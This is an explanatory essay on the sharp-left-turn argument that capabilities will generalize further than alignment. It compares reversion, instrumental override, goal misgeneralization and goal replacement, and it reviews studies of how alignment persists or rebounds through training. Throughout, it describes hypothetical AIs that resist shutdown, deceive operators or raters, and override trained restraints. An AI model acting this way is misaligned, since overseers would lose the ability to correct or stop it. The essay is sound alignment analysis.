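# What makes alignment fail in the sharp-left-turn argument

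## What is the sharp-left-turn argument, and why does its mechanism matter?

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in the development of artificial intelligence at which a system's abilities start to work far outside its training while its alignment does not. A system is aligned, roughly, if it pursues the goals its developers intended and holds back where they intended. The prediction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Both set it out in June 2022. If they are right, the methods that now keep AI systems well behaved will seem to work until they fail, and they will fail just as the systems become most dangerous. Most of the debate since then has been about whether they are right, but even people who accept the prediction disagree about what exactly would go wrong inside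 the AI.

### Training, and what lies outside it

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any document, from a physics lecture to a villain's speech in a thriller, and has no settled tendency to be helpful or harmless. In preference training, which comes later, developers reward or demonstrate the behaviour they want. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Preference training can also give the model a trained restraint, which is a tendency not to do something, such as resist shutdown.

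IBM's introductory explainer *What is LLM alignment?* describes most current alignment work as fine-tuning (smaller, later rounds of training) that discourages misbehaviour the base model picked up from its pretraining data. According to IBM, developers leave this until near the end, partly because further training might undo it. Alignment could therefore fail because the model may retain what it picked up in pretraining, or because later training may remove the effects of fine-tuning.

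A system generalizes when what it learned from its training examples also works on cases it never met there. Modest generalization is routine. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which probably practised on problems with known answers and then also did better on new science and mathematics problems. The sharp-left-turn argument is about a much stronger ability, which is to keep learning without new data from outside. To adapt another of Byrnes's examples, mathematicians shut away for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Humanity has learned in this way for centuries, and its discoveries have put people in situations unlike anything in their evolutionary past. If an AI could learn this way, its own discoveries would take it outside the conditions it was trained in, without anyone having to move it.

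Capability concerns what a system could do, and alignment concerns which of those things it does. A locksmith, for example, may be able to burgle houses but have no inclination to do it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tried to measure capability and alignment separately in 14 models. On a shopping task that all the models could do about equally well, their alignment scores still varied almost threefold. On two sets of harder tasks, where ability did vary, 39% of the variation in alignment between models was unrelated to ability, though the statistical support is borderline for one of the two, a collection of professional work tasks called GDPVal. These results suggest that differences in capability don't fully explain differences in alignment. However, they compare different models on ordinary work, so they don't show whether capability and alignment would diverge within one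 model as it became more capable.

### The thesis

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, to kill everyone. Several of them concern the conditions under which developers could train such a system to be safe. Developers cannot let an AI attempt something lethal and then penalize it afterwards, so they have to do alignment training where mistakes are survivable and rely on the results carrying over to conditions where mistakes are not. A task that changes the world is also too expensive to practice a thousand times. Becoming much more intelligent changes the conditions too, because it gives the system options it did not have before, and a problem that an early patch suppressed may come back.

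The points so far show that alignment has to generalize a long way, but not that it will fail to. Yudkowsky argues separately that it will fail, based on the different ways in which training shapes beliefs and goals. He ends with what he calls the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

The claim is conditional, so a model that behaves well today, while its abilities stay fairly close to its training, is not evidence against it. The claim is also comparative, because alignment might generalize quite well and still fall short if capabilities generalized further.

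Soares (2022) named the sharp left turn and forecast it in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point some team will have an AI that masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handed, probably without any training in its most impressive feats. He expects its alignment to fail to carry over in the same step. His main analogy is with human evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. The forecast does not require an AI that rewrites its own code in an accelerating loop. Soares points out that humans left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own minds. He has in mind whatever kind of generality humans have and chimpanzees lack.

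He illustrates the forecast with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains an AI in many video games and simulations, and finds that it readily pursues objectives they describe in English. They train it to let certain characters remove it from a game so that it will accept shutdown, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft so that it will keep its side effects small, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. All of this works, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the training against wishful thinking, which had taught the AI not to persuade itself that bad situations were unlikely, still carries over well to the new conditions. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the AI starts to want to stay on and to deceive its operators where that is useful.

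Answering a moral dilemma correctly is an ability, and Soares expects abilities to improve, so OpenMind misread its system's good answers when it took them as a sign of good character. Soares says in advance that he will not treat language models' competence at moral questions as much evidence either way. He admits that people who doubt him now may have little reason to stop doubting until it is too late. He writes that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could, possibly, seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability with no turn, though he does not specify the thresholds.

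More recent work in learning theory gives a way to state what OpenMind was missing. The classical framework, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, concerns how many examples a learner needs before it will, with high probability, make few errors on further examples of the same kind. It assumes one fixed measure of error and one fixed source of examples. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) replaces these with a family of requirements, which it calls proxies. Each proxy consists of a measure of error, a source of examples and a threshold for acceptable error. The developers see only some of the proxies, and the problem is to determine how many they must see before the system will do well on the rest. Any guarantee depends on assumptions that connect the proxies they saw to the ones they did not.

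OpenMind observed its AI leaving the game when a designated character said so, but never observed whether it would accept shutdown when it could easily prevent it. According to the sharp-left-turn argument, these behaviors aren't connected closely enough for the first to carry over to the second. Some writers argue instead that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because a robust motivation to be obedient can guide an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones nobody foresaw. Their argument depends heavily on the motivation being robust, and an AI that is obedient only in circumstances like those of its training would also have passed all of OpenMind's tests.

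### Three claims, and a missing cause

In August 2022 four researchers tried to make the argument more concrete. The first of them, Victoria Krakovna, works on AGI safety at the laboratory DeepMind, as the interview *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin* records. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided it into three claims:

1. Capabilities generalize far. An AI system performs well in many domains for which nobody optimized it.
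2. Alignment techniques that worked before fail during this transition, and developers would need techniques of a different kind.
3. Humans cannot intervene. Either the transition is too fast for them to notice, or they notice and cannot fix the alignment in time.

They also list two optional additions to the claim about capabilities, that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time and that this happens in a sudden jump. A jump could occur, for instance, if many skills had been improving steadily but the system couldn't make full use of them until it gained one more, such as an understanding of its own situation. Either addition would make the danger worse, but the argument needs neither, even though "sharp" suggests a jump. If alignment failed over two years and nobody managed to repair it, the outcome would be much the same as if it had failed in an afternoon.

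Krakovna and colleagues offer several concrete mechanisms by which capabilities could generalize far. Most involve learning or reasoning that moves from the training process into the running system, such as when the AI keeps notes for itself or finds a better way of thinking and applies it everywhere. They give no mechanism for the failure of alignment techniques, which they leave to a later post, but they do cite two arguments from *AGI Ruin*. One is that alignment has no simple core comparable to the core of general intelligence, which is compatible with nearly any account of how an AI loses its alignment. The other is that corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people responsible for the system, conflicts with effective goal-directed reasoning. The second argument is more specific, but it covers only correction and shutdown.

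The claim that earlier techniques fail describes only a result, so a reader could accept it without knowing what the AI would do differently or why.

### Four candidate mechanisms

Suppose developers train an assistant to accept shutdown, and it complies in every test. It later becomes much more capable, and when an operator tries to switch it off, it finds a way to stop them. At least four different things could have caused this.

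The first possibility is reversion, in which preference training has changed the assistant only superficially and its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions returns to what pretraining installed. The assistant would then resist because the base model would have continued the scene that way, having learned from a great deal of human writing in which characters resist.

It may instead be a case of instrumental override. The restraint is still in place, but the assistant is now capable enough to see that staying in operation is a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning one that helps with almost any goal, so it sets the restraint aside.

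In goal misgeneralization, the AI's goal was slightly wrong all along. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* treats this as the central problem of the last of three phases in AI development. For example, an assistant may have learned to seek its operators' approval, which in training always meant accepting shutdown. It still seeks approval, but it has now found ways to get it that require staying on.

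Finally, in goal replacement, further training for capability gives the assistant new goals. A review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, describes how this could happen. Training would favour a more coherent agent because it performs better, but nothing in the training would favour an agent with the old goals. The acceptance of shutdown would therefore disappear along with the looser bundle of habits that had included it.

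More than one of these explanations can apply at once. An AI that overrides a restraint must have some goal that the restraint obstructs, and that goal might well be a misgeneralized one. But they are different explanations, and finding one convincing is not a reason to believe the others.

The choice between them has practical consequences. A few weeks after his original post, Soares reviewed a range of current research proposals and asked, in effect, which would still work after the turn. That question is hard to answer for any proposal without some view of what the turn does to an AI.

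If alignment fails because the model reverts to its base model's behavior, the premise to check is how thoroughly preference training changes the model. We would expect the misbehaving assistant to resemble its base model and to be as inconsistent. Developers would try more preference training in more varied conditions, or cleaner pretraining text. It would also be unclear whether the failure came from greater capability or only from unfamiliar conditions.

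Instrumental override requires much more of the AI. It must have goals that extend beyond the current conversation, and enough foresight to see how shutdown would hinder them. The resulting failure would be selective. The AI would stay polite and keep declining to swear, because neither interferes with its goals, but its restraints against avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources would fail. More training of the same sort might not help much, since a more capable system would keep finding new situations in which those restraints hindered its goals. Developers would have to give it goals that provide no reason to resist, or make corrigibility one of its goals.

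Goal misgeneralization and goal replacement are easy to confuse because both end with an AI that competently pursues something its developers never intended. They differ in when the AI acquires the unintended goal. A misgeneralized goal has been there since the original training, so a clever enough test, in which approval and obedience required different actions, could have exposed it. A replacement goal comes from later training, so no test run before that training could have found it, and the developers would have to test again after every round.

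The mechanism also matters for one proposed safeguard, which is to rely on the AI itself to keep its goals intact as it becomes more capable. An AI has some reason to do this, since it will achieve its present goals better if its future self still holds them. This would help against goal replacement if the original goals were good, but it would make goal misgeneralization worse, because the AI would be protecting the wrong goal.

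## What does Soares's text say makes alignment fail?

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares argues that alignment fails when capabilities generalize because training draws AI systems towards general competence, and nothing draws them nearly as strongly towards the right goals. He adds that competence gives an AI reasons to defeat its trained restraints. Having the wrong goals and defeating one's restraints are different failures, and he moves from one to the other without saying so.

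### Why different training leads to similar abilities

Soares thinks good capabilities form something like an attractor, a state that a system tends to end up in from many different starting points. An AI that trains on strategy games and another that trains on repairing software learn different facts, but both score better if they revise their beliefs when the evidence changes and work out which of their actions will make a difference, so their training teaches them many of the same lessons. He compares these lessons to arithmetic, where the same few simple laws explain what happens when people pool and share out apples or coins. An AI that has learned laws of this kind for thinking and acting can use them in fields it never trained in.

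The attractor is also part of Soares's reason for expecting a sharp left turn. Natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight or any understanding of minds, which would be surprising if general intelligence were a small target. He also doesn't think an AI has to get close to ideal reasoning before it can do impressive things, since humans are far from ideal and can still do vastly more than chimpanzees.

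Soares asserts the attractor more than he argues for it. Ronny Fernandez, whom a reader quoted under the post, gives one argument for it. He thinks ideal agency has a short description and many workable approximations, while corrigibility and human values need much longer descriptions. A search through possible minds would then find effective agents easily, but only a small share of them would be agents that people would be glad to have built. His evidence is his own practice at finding short descriptions, which may not persuade others. Another commenter had the opposite experience, having looked for firm foundations in probability theory, the scientific method and ethics and found them shakier than expected. The success of human science across many fields suggests that some general method exists, but it is less clear whether that method is simple or whether it includes pursuing goals as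 well as thinking accurately.

### What the attractor leaves open

Soares writes that the attractor has a free parameter, which is what the AI optimizes for. The rest of the attractor's structure doesn't determine it. A simplified program illustrates this. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey of arguments about AI catastrophe, credits the program to Rohin Shah. The program lists possible plans and uses a world model, W, to predict the consequences of each. It then scores those consequences with a metric, M, and carries out the plan *p* with the highest score, M(W(*p*)). No real system could run this program, because it would take far too much computation, but Shah expects training to produce something that approximates it.

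A more accurate W makes the program more effective whatever M is. M could be the number of paperclips in the world or the number of people in good health, and every other line of the program would stay the same. Writers at MIRI use the term "orthogonality" for this independence of goals from intelligence. Yudkowsky says at the start of *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, that he assumes readers already accept it.

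However, a free parameter doesn't have to move. If the developers set M correctly before the turn and it stayed there, a better W would make the AI better at doing what they wanted, even though nothing was pulling M towards good values. The attractor and its free parameter therefore can't explain the failure by themselves. Soares also needs M to be wrong before the turn, or something that changes it or interferes with it.

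Yudkowsky gives the fuller account of why M would be wrong. When an AI has a false belief, it makes predictions that fail, and training corrects the belief. The correction tends to improve the AI's other beliefs too, since they all describe the same world. A wrong goal produces no failed predictions. As long as the actions that win operators' approval are also the ones that help them, an assistant that only seeks approval gets the same score as one that wants to help, so training doesn't favour the helpful one. Experience after training won't correct the goal either. An AI that wants paperclips may learn that it was wrong about how to make them, but no experiment will show it that paperclips are the wrong thing to want. Careful reflection may not help, because Yudkowsky thinks many different goals are stable under reflection, meaning that an AI could examine its goal thoroughly and still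 endorse it.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes applies this to an AI that makes discoveries on its own. The AI can use experiments and consistency checks to learn which ideas are true and which plans work, but it has no equally reliable test of whether an outcome is good.

People can supply some of that correction. Byrnes reports an argument from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. Human feedback could therefore teach an AI about actions well beyond anyone's present abilities. Yudkowsky replies that people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings exactly will learn the errors too. He adds that a capable AI can get high ratings by deceiving the raters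 or replacing them.

These replies show that human feedback is a less reliable check on goals than the physical world is on beliefs. That is probably enough to support Soares's claim, which is only that nothing pulls an AI's goals in the right direction as strongly as the attractor pulls its abilities. But a weaker pull might still produce acceptable goals, and neither Soares nor Yudkowsky estimates how wrong the goals would be. Yudkowsky also claims that alignment has no simple core, which is a reason to think that training won't easily find good goals, but not that an AI which had them would lose them.

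### Why competence would work against restraints

Soares first introduces a pressure against alignment when he writes that moving into the attractor is liable to break alignment properties the AI already has. His reason is that highly capable systems have instrumental incentives that conflict with what he calls alignment patches, such as training to accept shutdown or to keep side effects small. He describes these patches as something like reflexes or intuitions that have to compete with the incentive to survive. He expects them to lose, just as people give up their old mistakes in arithmetic once they have worked out the general rules.

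Yudkowsky also uses arithmetic when he compares making an AI corrigible to taking a system that has learned addition and training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The training might work on the problems it covers, but on unfamiliar ones the system would probably apply its general grasp of addition instead. He adds that the AI's general intelligence isn't neutral about shutdown, though it might be neutral about other matters on which developers wanted it to have an opinion.

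The two failures differ mainly in how general competence affects them. Competence doesn't favor any particular final goals, so an AI could in principle have good ones and keep them. But it does work against accepting shutdown, because an AI that is good at achieving things can see that it will achieve less when it is off. One reply under Soares's post says, in terms of attractors, that human values are only a very small target, while corrigibility actively repels the AI.

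The comparison with arithmetic is too strong, though. The sum of 222 and 222 is 444 whatever anyone wants, but accepting shutdown is a mistake only for an AI with a goal that shutdown would hinder. If the AI's goal included deferring to its operators, letting them switch it off would not be a mistake. So the comparison holds only if developers have failed to make deference part of what the AI wants. Yudkowsky has a reason to expect this. He reports that researchers at MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an AI that would accept shutdown but wouldn't try to bring it about, and that they didn't find one. One institute's failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, but not that training could never produce such an agent. Yudkowsky himself says that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible to solve in principle.

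Even a good goal can give an AI a reason to resist being shut down. Yudkowsky's example is that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and he thinks the same holds for almost any goal. A robot that wants to bring its owner coffee has a reason to stay on, and so would one that wanted to cure a disease. But the strength of the incentive depends on the goal. Shah's version of the argument in *Threat Model Literature Review* requires a metric on which the AI could score much better if it had far more resources. An AI that cared only about finishing its current reply would have much less use for a bigger data centre.

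Richard Ngo raised the most important objection to this step. He accepts that accurate thinking and coherent pursuit of goals, which includes avoiding shutdown, each have a logical structure, but he asks why an AI wouldn't learn something close to the first well before the second. He points out that someone before the industrial revolution could have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, so people who were about to control enormous amounts of energy would soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making matter takes far more energy than anyone can produce. *Threat Model Literature Review* credits his comment and concludes that developers might get a superhuman tool before they get a superhuman agent. In that case, abilities could generalize a long way with very little incentive to resist shutdown, at least for a while. Soares doesn't answer this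 objection in his seven paragraphs, where he treats becoming good at thinking and becoming good at pursuing goals as one process.

### Revealed or broken?

The table sorts the phrases with which Soares explains the failure.

| What Soares writes | Does the AI change? | Mechanism that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment properties are "revealed to be shallow" | No | Goal misgeneralization |
| What the AI optimizes for is a "free parameter" | He doesn't say | Goal misgeneralization if it was wrong before the turn, goal replacement if training changes it |
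| The AI "starts wanting to avoid shutdown" | It adopts a new means to its goals | Instrumental override |
| Restraints get "steamrolled" by the incentive to survive | Its restraints stop working | Instrumental override |
| The turn is liable to "break" alignment properties | Yes | Instrumental override or goal replacement |
| General intelligence "does not make them motivated by your objectives" | No | Goal misgeneralization |

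"Revealed" and "break" seem to conflict, because "revealed" implies that the AI's alignment was already shallow before the turn, while "break" implies that it was sound until then.

Some of the conflict between "revealed" and "break" disappears if the two words apply to different things. Soares writes "revealed" just before he turns to evolution and what motivates humans. He writes "break" just before the passage about incentives, where his examples are shutdown and low impact. His summary also says separately that the turn ruins developers' ability to direct the AI and that it breaks the constraints they hoped would keep it corrigible. So he could consistently mean that the AI's goals were never right and that its restraints were real but too weak. On that reading, OpenMind's AI did have a habit of leaving the game when an operator told it to, but it never had the goal its developers thought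 they had given it.

The same event can both break a restraint and reveal that it was weak, as when a rope that can hold 50 kilograms snaps under 100. Similarly, an AI might accept shutdown only because it has never seen a good reason to resist, and its restraint would then be both shallow and breakable. Goals are harder to describe this way. If the AI had the intended goal before the turn and has a different one afterwards, something changed the goal, and it would be wrong to say that the turn revealed a fault.

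A few passages don't fit this division. In a footnote to the sentence about breaking, Soares describes people who become cleverer but keep their old appetites, so their motivations don't change at all. He also describes the solution as keeping a system aligned through the turn or making it aligned afterwards, and the first option requires a system that was aligned to begin with. One reply under the post, probably by Rob Bensinger, who helped to write the post, compares capabilities to the Grand Canyon and human values to a teacup. If something carries the teacup while rolling down into the canyon, the teacup is likely to break. The comparison applies only "insofar as" the system was aligned before the turn. In it, the size of the change causes the damage, and incentives aren't mentioned. A later reviewer went further and read the post as claiming that training replaces one set of goals with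 another.

Readers can't determine what Soares meant from single words in the post. Soares warned that he wasn't very happy with how it had turned out. He had taken it from a longer draft, and Bensinger had rearranged some of it and added text.

*Threat Model Literature Review* classifies Soares's argument as goal misgeneralization that leads an AI to seek power. The review interprets him as saying that current techniques never set the AI's goal correctly, and that a sufficiently capable AI can see through those techniques and work around them. It suggests he may also be describing specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong thing and the AI learns to provide it. It chooses goal misgeneralization because alignment techniques fail to generalize, which it counts as a form of goal misgeneralization. That is a very broad use of the term, since almost any failure outside training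 would qualify. In the narrower sense, which concerns only the goal an AI has learned, the term covers just part of Soares's explanation, because it doesn't include an AI working around restraints.

### Diamonds, truthfulness and the follow-up post

Soares separates the two failures more clearly in the July 2022 follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He imagines developers who want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond and don't care whether it is corrigible. They could train the AI to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expects that after the turn it would still "wander off" and do something else, as humans did when they invented birth control. Instrumental override can't explain this failure, because the AI has no trained restraints to override. The AI must either have learned a goal that was never quite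 diamond or have changed its goal along the way.

He then supposes that developers have made an AI that still aims to tell the truth after the turn. He writes that they would still have to make it corrigible, or it would cause human extinction, presumably because it would have the usual incentives to gain resources and avoid interference. This AI has kept exactly the goal its developers chose, although that goal leaves out most of what people care about. So he thinks an AI losing its intended goal and an AI defeating its restraints are separate failures, and either can happen without the other.

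The follow-up also contains Soares's clearest statement that something was wrong before the turn. One research plan was to train a second system to report what the AI knows, so that developers could catch the AI considering deception and train that out. Soares objects that after the turn the AI would suddenly have to deal with misalignments that it "previously didn't notice within itself". This wording fits "revealed" much better than "break". It also suggests that the AI has no definite wrong goal, but has various tendencies that start to conflict with its developers' wishes only when it can do more with them.

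Soares also paraphrases an objection from the researcher Vivek Hebbar, warning that he may have got it wrong. The objection is that each step of training adjusts the AI according to how well it promoted what the developers value, which teaches it something about both how to be effective and what to aim for. With a perfect measure of success, developers could keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that he expects many of the AI's gains to come from outside training, just as much of what humans can do now comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI could gain a great deal of ability this way without becoming any more aligned.

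His reply explains why alignment might stop improving, but not why it would get worse. Someone who learned honesty from their parents doesn't usually become dishonest by learning physics from a textbook. To conclude that alignment fails, Soares again has to assume that the AI's goals were already somewhat wrong, or that its new abilities give it reasons to drop its restraints. The reply also counts a little against goal replacement. If the new abilities don't come from further training, then further training doesn't replace the AI's goals, and the AI would have to change them through its own thinking.

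### Does he describe a return to earlier dispositions?

When Soares explains the failure, he never describes reversion. His word "patches" comes closest, because removing a patch exposes what it covered, which in a language model could be the base model's dispositions. "Shallow" could suggest the same thing. Yudkowsky's warning that suppressed problems may come back supports this reading more strongly. A reader who knows how developers build chatbots could reasonably take these passages to mean that preference training is a thin layer over pretraining.

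Some of Soares's and Yudkowsky's vocabulary is compatible with reversion, but both give a different reason for the patches to fail. Soares's reason is the incentive to survive, which an AI would have whatever its earlier habits were. He also mentions no earlier stage in OpenMind's training whose habits could return. In his comparison with arithmetic, people abandon old errors because they have learned something new. Yudkowsky's warning comes in a passage about how greater intelligence gives a system new options and new ways of thinking. He later predicts that patches to an AI's thought processes would fail because a superintelligence would be "thinking very different thoughts", whereas under reversion we would expect familiar ones.

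### The argument in premises

Soares never sets his argument out formally. The version below fills in his steps from Yudkowsky's where they are missing.

1. Many different training tasks reward the same general methods of forming accurate beliefs and choosing effective actions, so enough training will give an AI those methods.
2. An AI with those methods can become highly capable in fields far outside its training, partly through learning that its developers don't control.
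3. The methods work for almost any final goal, and an AI doesn't acquire good goals just by becoming more capable.
4. Training checks how an AI behaves in the situations it covers. Many different goals would lead to the same behaviour there, and later experience corrects the AI's beliefs without correcting its goals.
5. The highly capable AI will therefore probably have an unintended goal. *The argument needs an unintended goal from this point on.*
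6. With most goals, an AI will achieve more if it stays in operation, gains resources and avoids interference. *Instrumental incentives enter here.*
7. Training to accept shutdown or limit side effects gives the AI local habits, and doesn't make deference to its operators part of what it wants.
8. A sufficiently capable AI will notice when these habits obstruct its goal, and will act on the goal.
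9. The AI will therefore defeat its restraints and use its abilities for something its developers never intended.

Premises 6 to 8 would apply to many AIs with good goals, including the robot that wants to bring coffee. The unintended goal in premise 5 makes an AI's resistance to being stopped dangerous. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted exactly what people would want on reflection could safely ignore attempts to stop it, though he thinks nobody could build one on the first try. Without the incentives in premises 6 to 8, an AI with an unintended goal might still do harm, but its operators could switch it off and try again.

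Premise 5 doesn't specify when the AI acquires its unintended goal, so it is compatible with both goal misgeneralization and goal replacement. Premise 4 supports either, because if checking behaviour can't identify the right goal at the start, it can't protect that goal later.

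## Does the argument predict a return to pretrained dispositions?

Soares doesn't describe a return to pretrained dispositions. Alignment could still fail this way after a sharp left turn if trained behaviour tends to give way to whatever came before it, as it sometimes does in animals.

### The raccoon and the pigs

Keller and Marian Breland ran a business in Arkansas that trained animals for fairs, shop displays and television commercials. They used operant conditioning, in which the trainer rewards an animal, usually with food, for doing what the trainer wants. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They made a living from the method, but it also failed in ways that nothing in their background had prepared them for.

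The Brelands wanted a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It would rub the coin against the inside of the box, pull it out again and clutch it for several seconds before releasing it. When the Brelands began requiring two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing never earned food, yet it got steadily worse, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

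They also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank several feet away, usually four or five coins for each reward. At first a pig would run eagerly back and forth. Over weeks or months it slowed down, because on the way it would drop the coin, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Pig after pig developed the habit. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough to eat in a day.

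The Brelands recognized these habits as the ways each species deals with food. Pigs root, and a raccoon's rubbing and washing may help it get the shell off a crayfish. The Brelands called the effect instinctive drift. When an animal has strong instincts close to the trained behaviour, its behaviour gradually moves towards the instinct, even if that delays the reward or means the animal loses it.

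The drift was bad for the animals. The Brelands first suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough to work, so they made them hungrier, and the rooting got stronger. But a hungrier pig had more reason to carry its coins straight to the bank. If the pigs had been dropping their training because it kept them from what they wanted, as in instrumental override, more hunger should have made them more efficient. The pigs also hadn't become any cleverer, and they were still doing the same job in a familiar place.

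But drift was far from universal. The Brelands reported it where an instinct was close to the trained behaviour, and even there some animals did not drift. When they taught chickens to peck toy capsules off a slide, about a fifth of the birds began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor, while most of the rest behaved as trained. If language models drift in a similar way, we would expect preference training to fail mainly where pretraining left a strong pattern for similar situations.

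### Elasticity in language models

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models do have a tendency of this sort, which it calls elasticity. A model is elastic if, after developers align it with one dataset, a simple procedure and a much smaller dataset can bring it back close to its earlier behaviour. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its existing behaviour. Rebound is the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return faster when new training pushes it the other way.

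Ji and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. If a model gives the next word a high probability, it needs only a few bits to encode that word. A model has limited capacity, so it does best overall by compressing its largest dataset well at the expense of the small ones. The researchers compare this to a region that puts its resources into a big city before its villages.

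They then consider what happens when someone adds a small third dataset, such as a later round of fine-tuning. The model gets worse at compressing both the pretraining data and the alignment data, but the losses are unequal. Up to a constant factor,

loss on alignment data ≈ *k* × loss on pretraining data,

where *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Since *k* is very large, a disturbance that hardly affects what the model learned in pretraining can wipe out its alignment. The model behaves like two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the weaker spring stretches much further.

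The proof treats the model as if it had learned all three datasets at once, which is a serious simplification. In real training, the model learns the datasets in order, and a few thousand examples at the end can change its behaviour far more than the same examples would if mixed into trillions of words at the beginning. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. I therefore put more weight on the experiments.

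To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three snapshots during each run. They then trained earlier snapshots to imitate later ones, and later snapshots to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards was easier, with lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples (positive film reviews or safe answers), and then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones (negative reviews or unsafe answers). The models with more good training started out better and fell faster, and then the decline levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a sign that the models were back near their pretrained behaviour. But a model would also level off once it had learned to produce negative reviews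 or unsafe answers, whatever its base model was like.

Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the larger ones lost their alignment faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same was true of TinyLlama models trained on more text, within a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Since larger models with more pretraining are usually more capable, this is some evidence that capable models lose their alignment more easily. But the models in the study lost their alignment only after being trained on bad examples, not just because they were large.

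Later work has found the same pattern. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) reports that models returned rapidly to their baseline under reversed training, however long the original training had lasted. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the training examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted cause the most reversion, so developers might limit the damage by choosing examples carefully.

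Elasticity also suggests a simple reason why capabilities would outlast alignment. A model gets most of its knowledge from an enormous body of text and its restraints from a much smaller one, so a disturbance removes the restraints first. This explanation doesn't require an attractor or incentives. However, it also applies to anything else a model learns late and from little data, including skills. Leading developers now teach much of a model's reasoning after pretraining, and a model that reverted fully to its base would lose that reasoning too.

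### Changing what the model read

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only what the text included about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. The others got ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems either misbehaved or behaved well in high-stakes situations. Some of these models got the synthetic documents throughout pretraining, as about 1% of the text, and others got them only near the end.

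The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The misaligned action always had instrumental appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Finally, every model went through the same preference training, first on about two million example conversations and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

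| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misbehaving AIs added in the last tenth | 67% | 45% |
| Misbehaving AIs added in the last hundredth | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AIs added in the last tenth | 6% | 24% |
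| Well-behaved AIs added in the last hundredth | 1% | 15% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects how it acts, and some of the effect survives preference training. But preference training also had a substantial effect, moving some models by more than 20 percentage points and narrowing the range from 1–74% to 13–46%. The models trained on text about well-behaved AIs got somewhat worse after preference training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to safety examples that dealt with misuse, such as toxic content, rather than with AIs seeking power.

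Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, but they don't have a settled explanation. The result is a reason not to assume that bad text in pretraining always leads to a bad assistant.

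These scores show that dispositions persist through preference training, which is different from reversion. Tice and colleagues also tested for reversion by training the finished models on another 1.9 million conversations, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, to see whether harmless capability training would undo the alignment. The models generally stayed as aligned as they had been after preference training, and showed no sign of the elasticity that the earlier experiments had suggested they would.

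The two studies may not conflict. Ji and colleagues aligned their models with at most 10,000 examples in the rebound experiment and then trained them to do the opposite. Tice and colleagues used millions of examples and then trained their models on something unrelated. Unrelated training is the more relevant test for the sharp left turn, since developers who want a more capable AI usually won't be training it to be unsafe. But Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-option questions, with one training run for each model, and left out reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which might disturb a model more.

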